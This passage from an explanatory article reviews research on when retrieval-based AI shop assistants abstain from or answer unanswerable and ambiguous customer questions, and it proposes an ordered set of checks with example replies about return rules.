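| Unanswerable questions: abstained | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| False premises only: abstained | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing details only: abstained | 27.7% | 22.0% |

The test counts a request for clarification as abstaining, so the last row suggests that models searched for an answer when they should have asked the user.

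Even so, searching is usually worthwhile. Suppose every additional correct answer replaced an abstention, and every lost abstention became a wrong answer. If *u* is the share of unanswerable questions, searching improves the average score when

13.3 × (1 − u) > 7.0 × k × u

At *k* = 4, this holds as long as fewer than about 32% of questions are unanswerable. But most of the benefit comes from the early searches. When the researchers varied the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, the model's accuracy rose sharply with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off, while its rate of correct abstention kept falling. Thakur and colleagues likewise found in DeclineCraft that repeated retrieval reduced correct abstention with almost no gain in accuracy.

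The retrieved documents seem to explain much of this. Faced with an unanswerable question, the models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time when all the relevant documents appeared to support an answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated that there was none. Documents of the second kind are rare, because people seldom write down what isn't known. A shop can write some itself, such as a help page stating that staff decide mattress returns case by case. In the study, however, adding artificial documents of this kind raised correct abstention by only 3.6 points, partly because the search often ranked them too low.

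Instructions helped more. Telling six models that abstaining was a valid response raised correct abstention from 50% to 60% but lowered accuracy on the answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. GPT-4o-mini abstained less after a series of answerable questions, so a shop should test its assistant mid-conversation as well as at the start.

### An order of checks for the shop

The evidence suggests the following order of checks for the shop's assistant. It is a synthesis of the studies' findings, not a tested procedure.

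1. Read the conversation and the customer's order history. If the customer has already mentioned a coat, "this" needs no clarifying.
2. List the likely readings and search once for each, because a search for the vague wording may return the rules for only one product.
3. Check separately for each reading whether the passages contain the answer.
4. If they answer none of the readings, ask for a detail only if it could lead the search to a different page. Otherwise, try one more search with other words or another source, and then abstain.
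5. If all the likely readings are covered and have the same answer, give it.
6. If the answers differ or some readings are uncovered, list the known rules when they are few and short. If one covered reading is dominant, answer for it and state the assumption. Otherwise ask, offering options from the documents and "something else".
7. Before sending an answer, check that a passage supports it.

| Request | What the checks find | Reply |
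|---|---|---|
| "Can I return this coat after 30 days?" | One reading, which the pages cover | "Yes, you have 60 days." |
| "Can I return this mattress after 30 days?" | One reading, which neither the pages nor a second search covers | "I can't find a rule for mattresses. Our staff can check for you." |
| "Can I return this after 30 days?" | Different rules for coats and laptops, and none for mattresses | "Clothing can go back within 60 days and electronics within 14. If it's something else, our staff can check." |
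| "Can I swap this?" | No rule for any product | "I can't find any information about exchanges. Our staff can help." |

Unlike an assistant that searches first, the system proposed by He and colleagues can ask a question before searching. This order saves a search, but the system would ask the customer which product to swap before a search showed that the pages don't mention exchanges.

The main risk is that mistakes accumulate. If a request has to pass four checks and each is right 90% of the time, all four will be right only about 66% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. The check in step 3 is probably the weakest, because models easily mistake a passage on the right subject for an answer. The shop could test this by removing rules from its help pages, running clear and vague requests from past chats through the checks, and recording which step fails.
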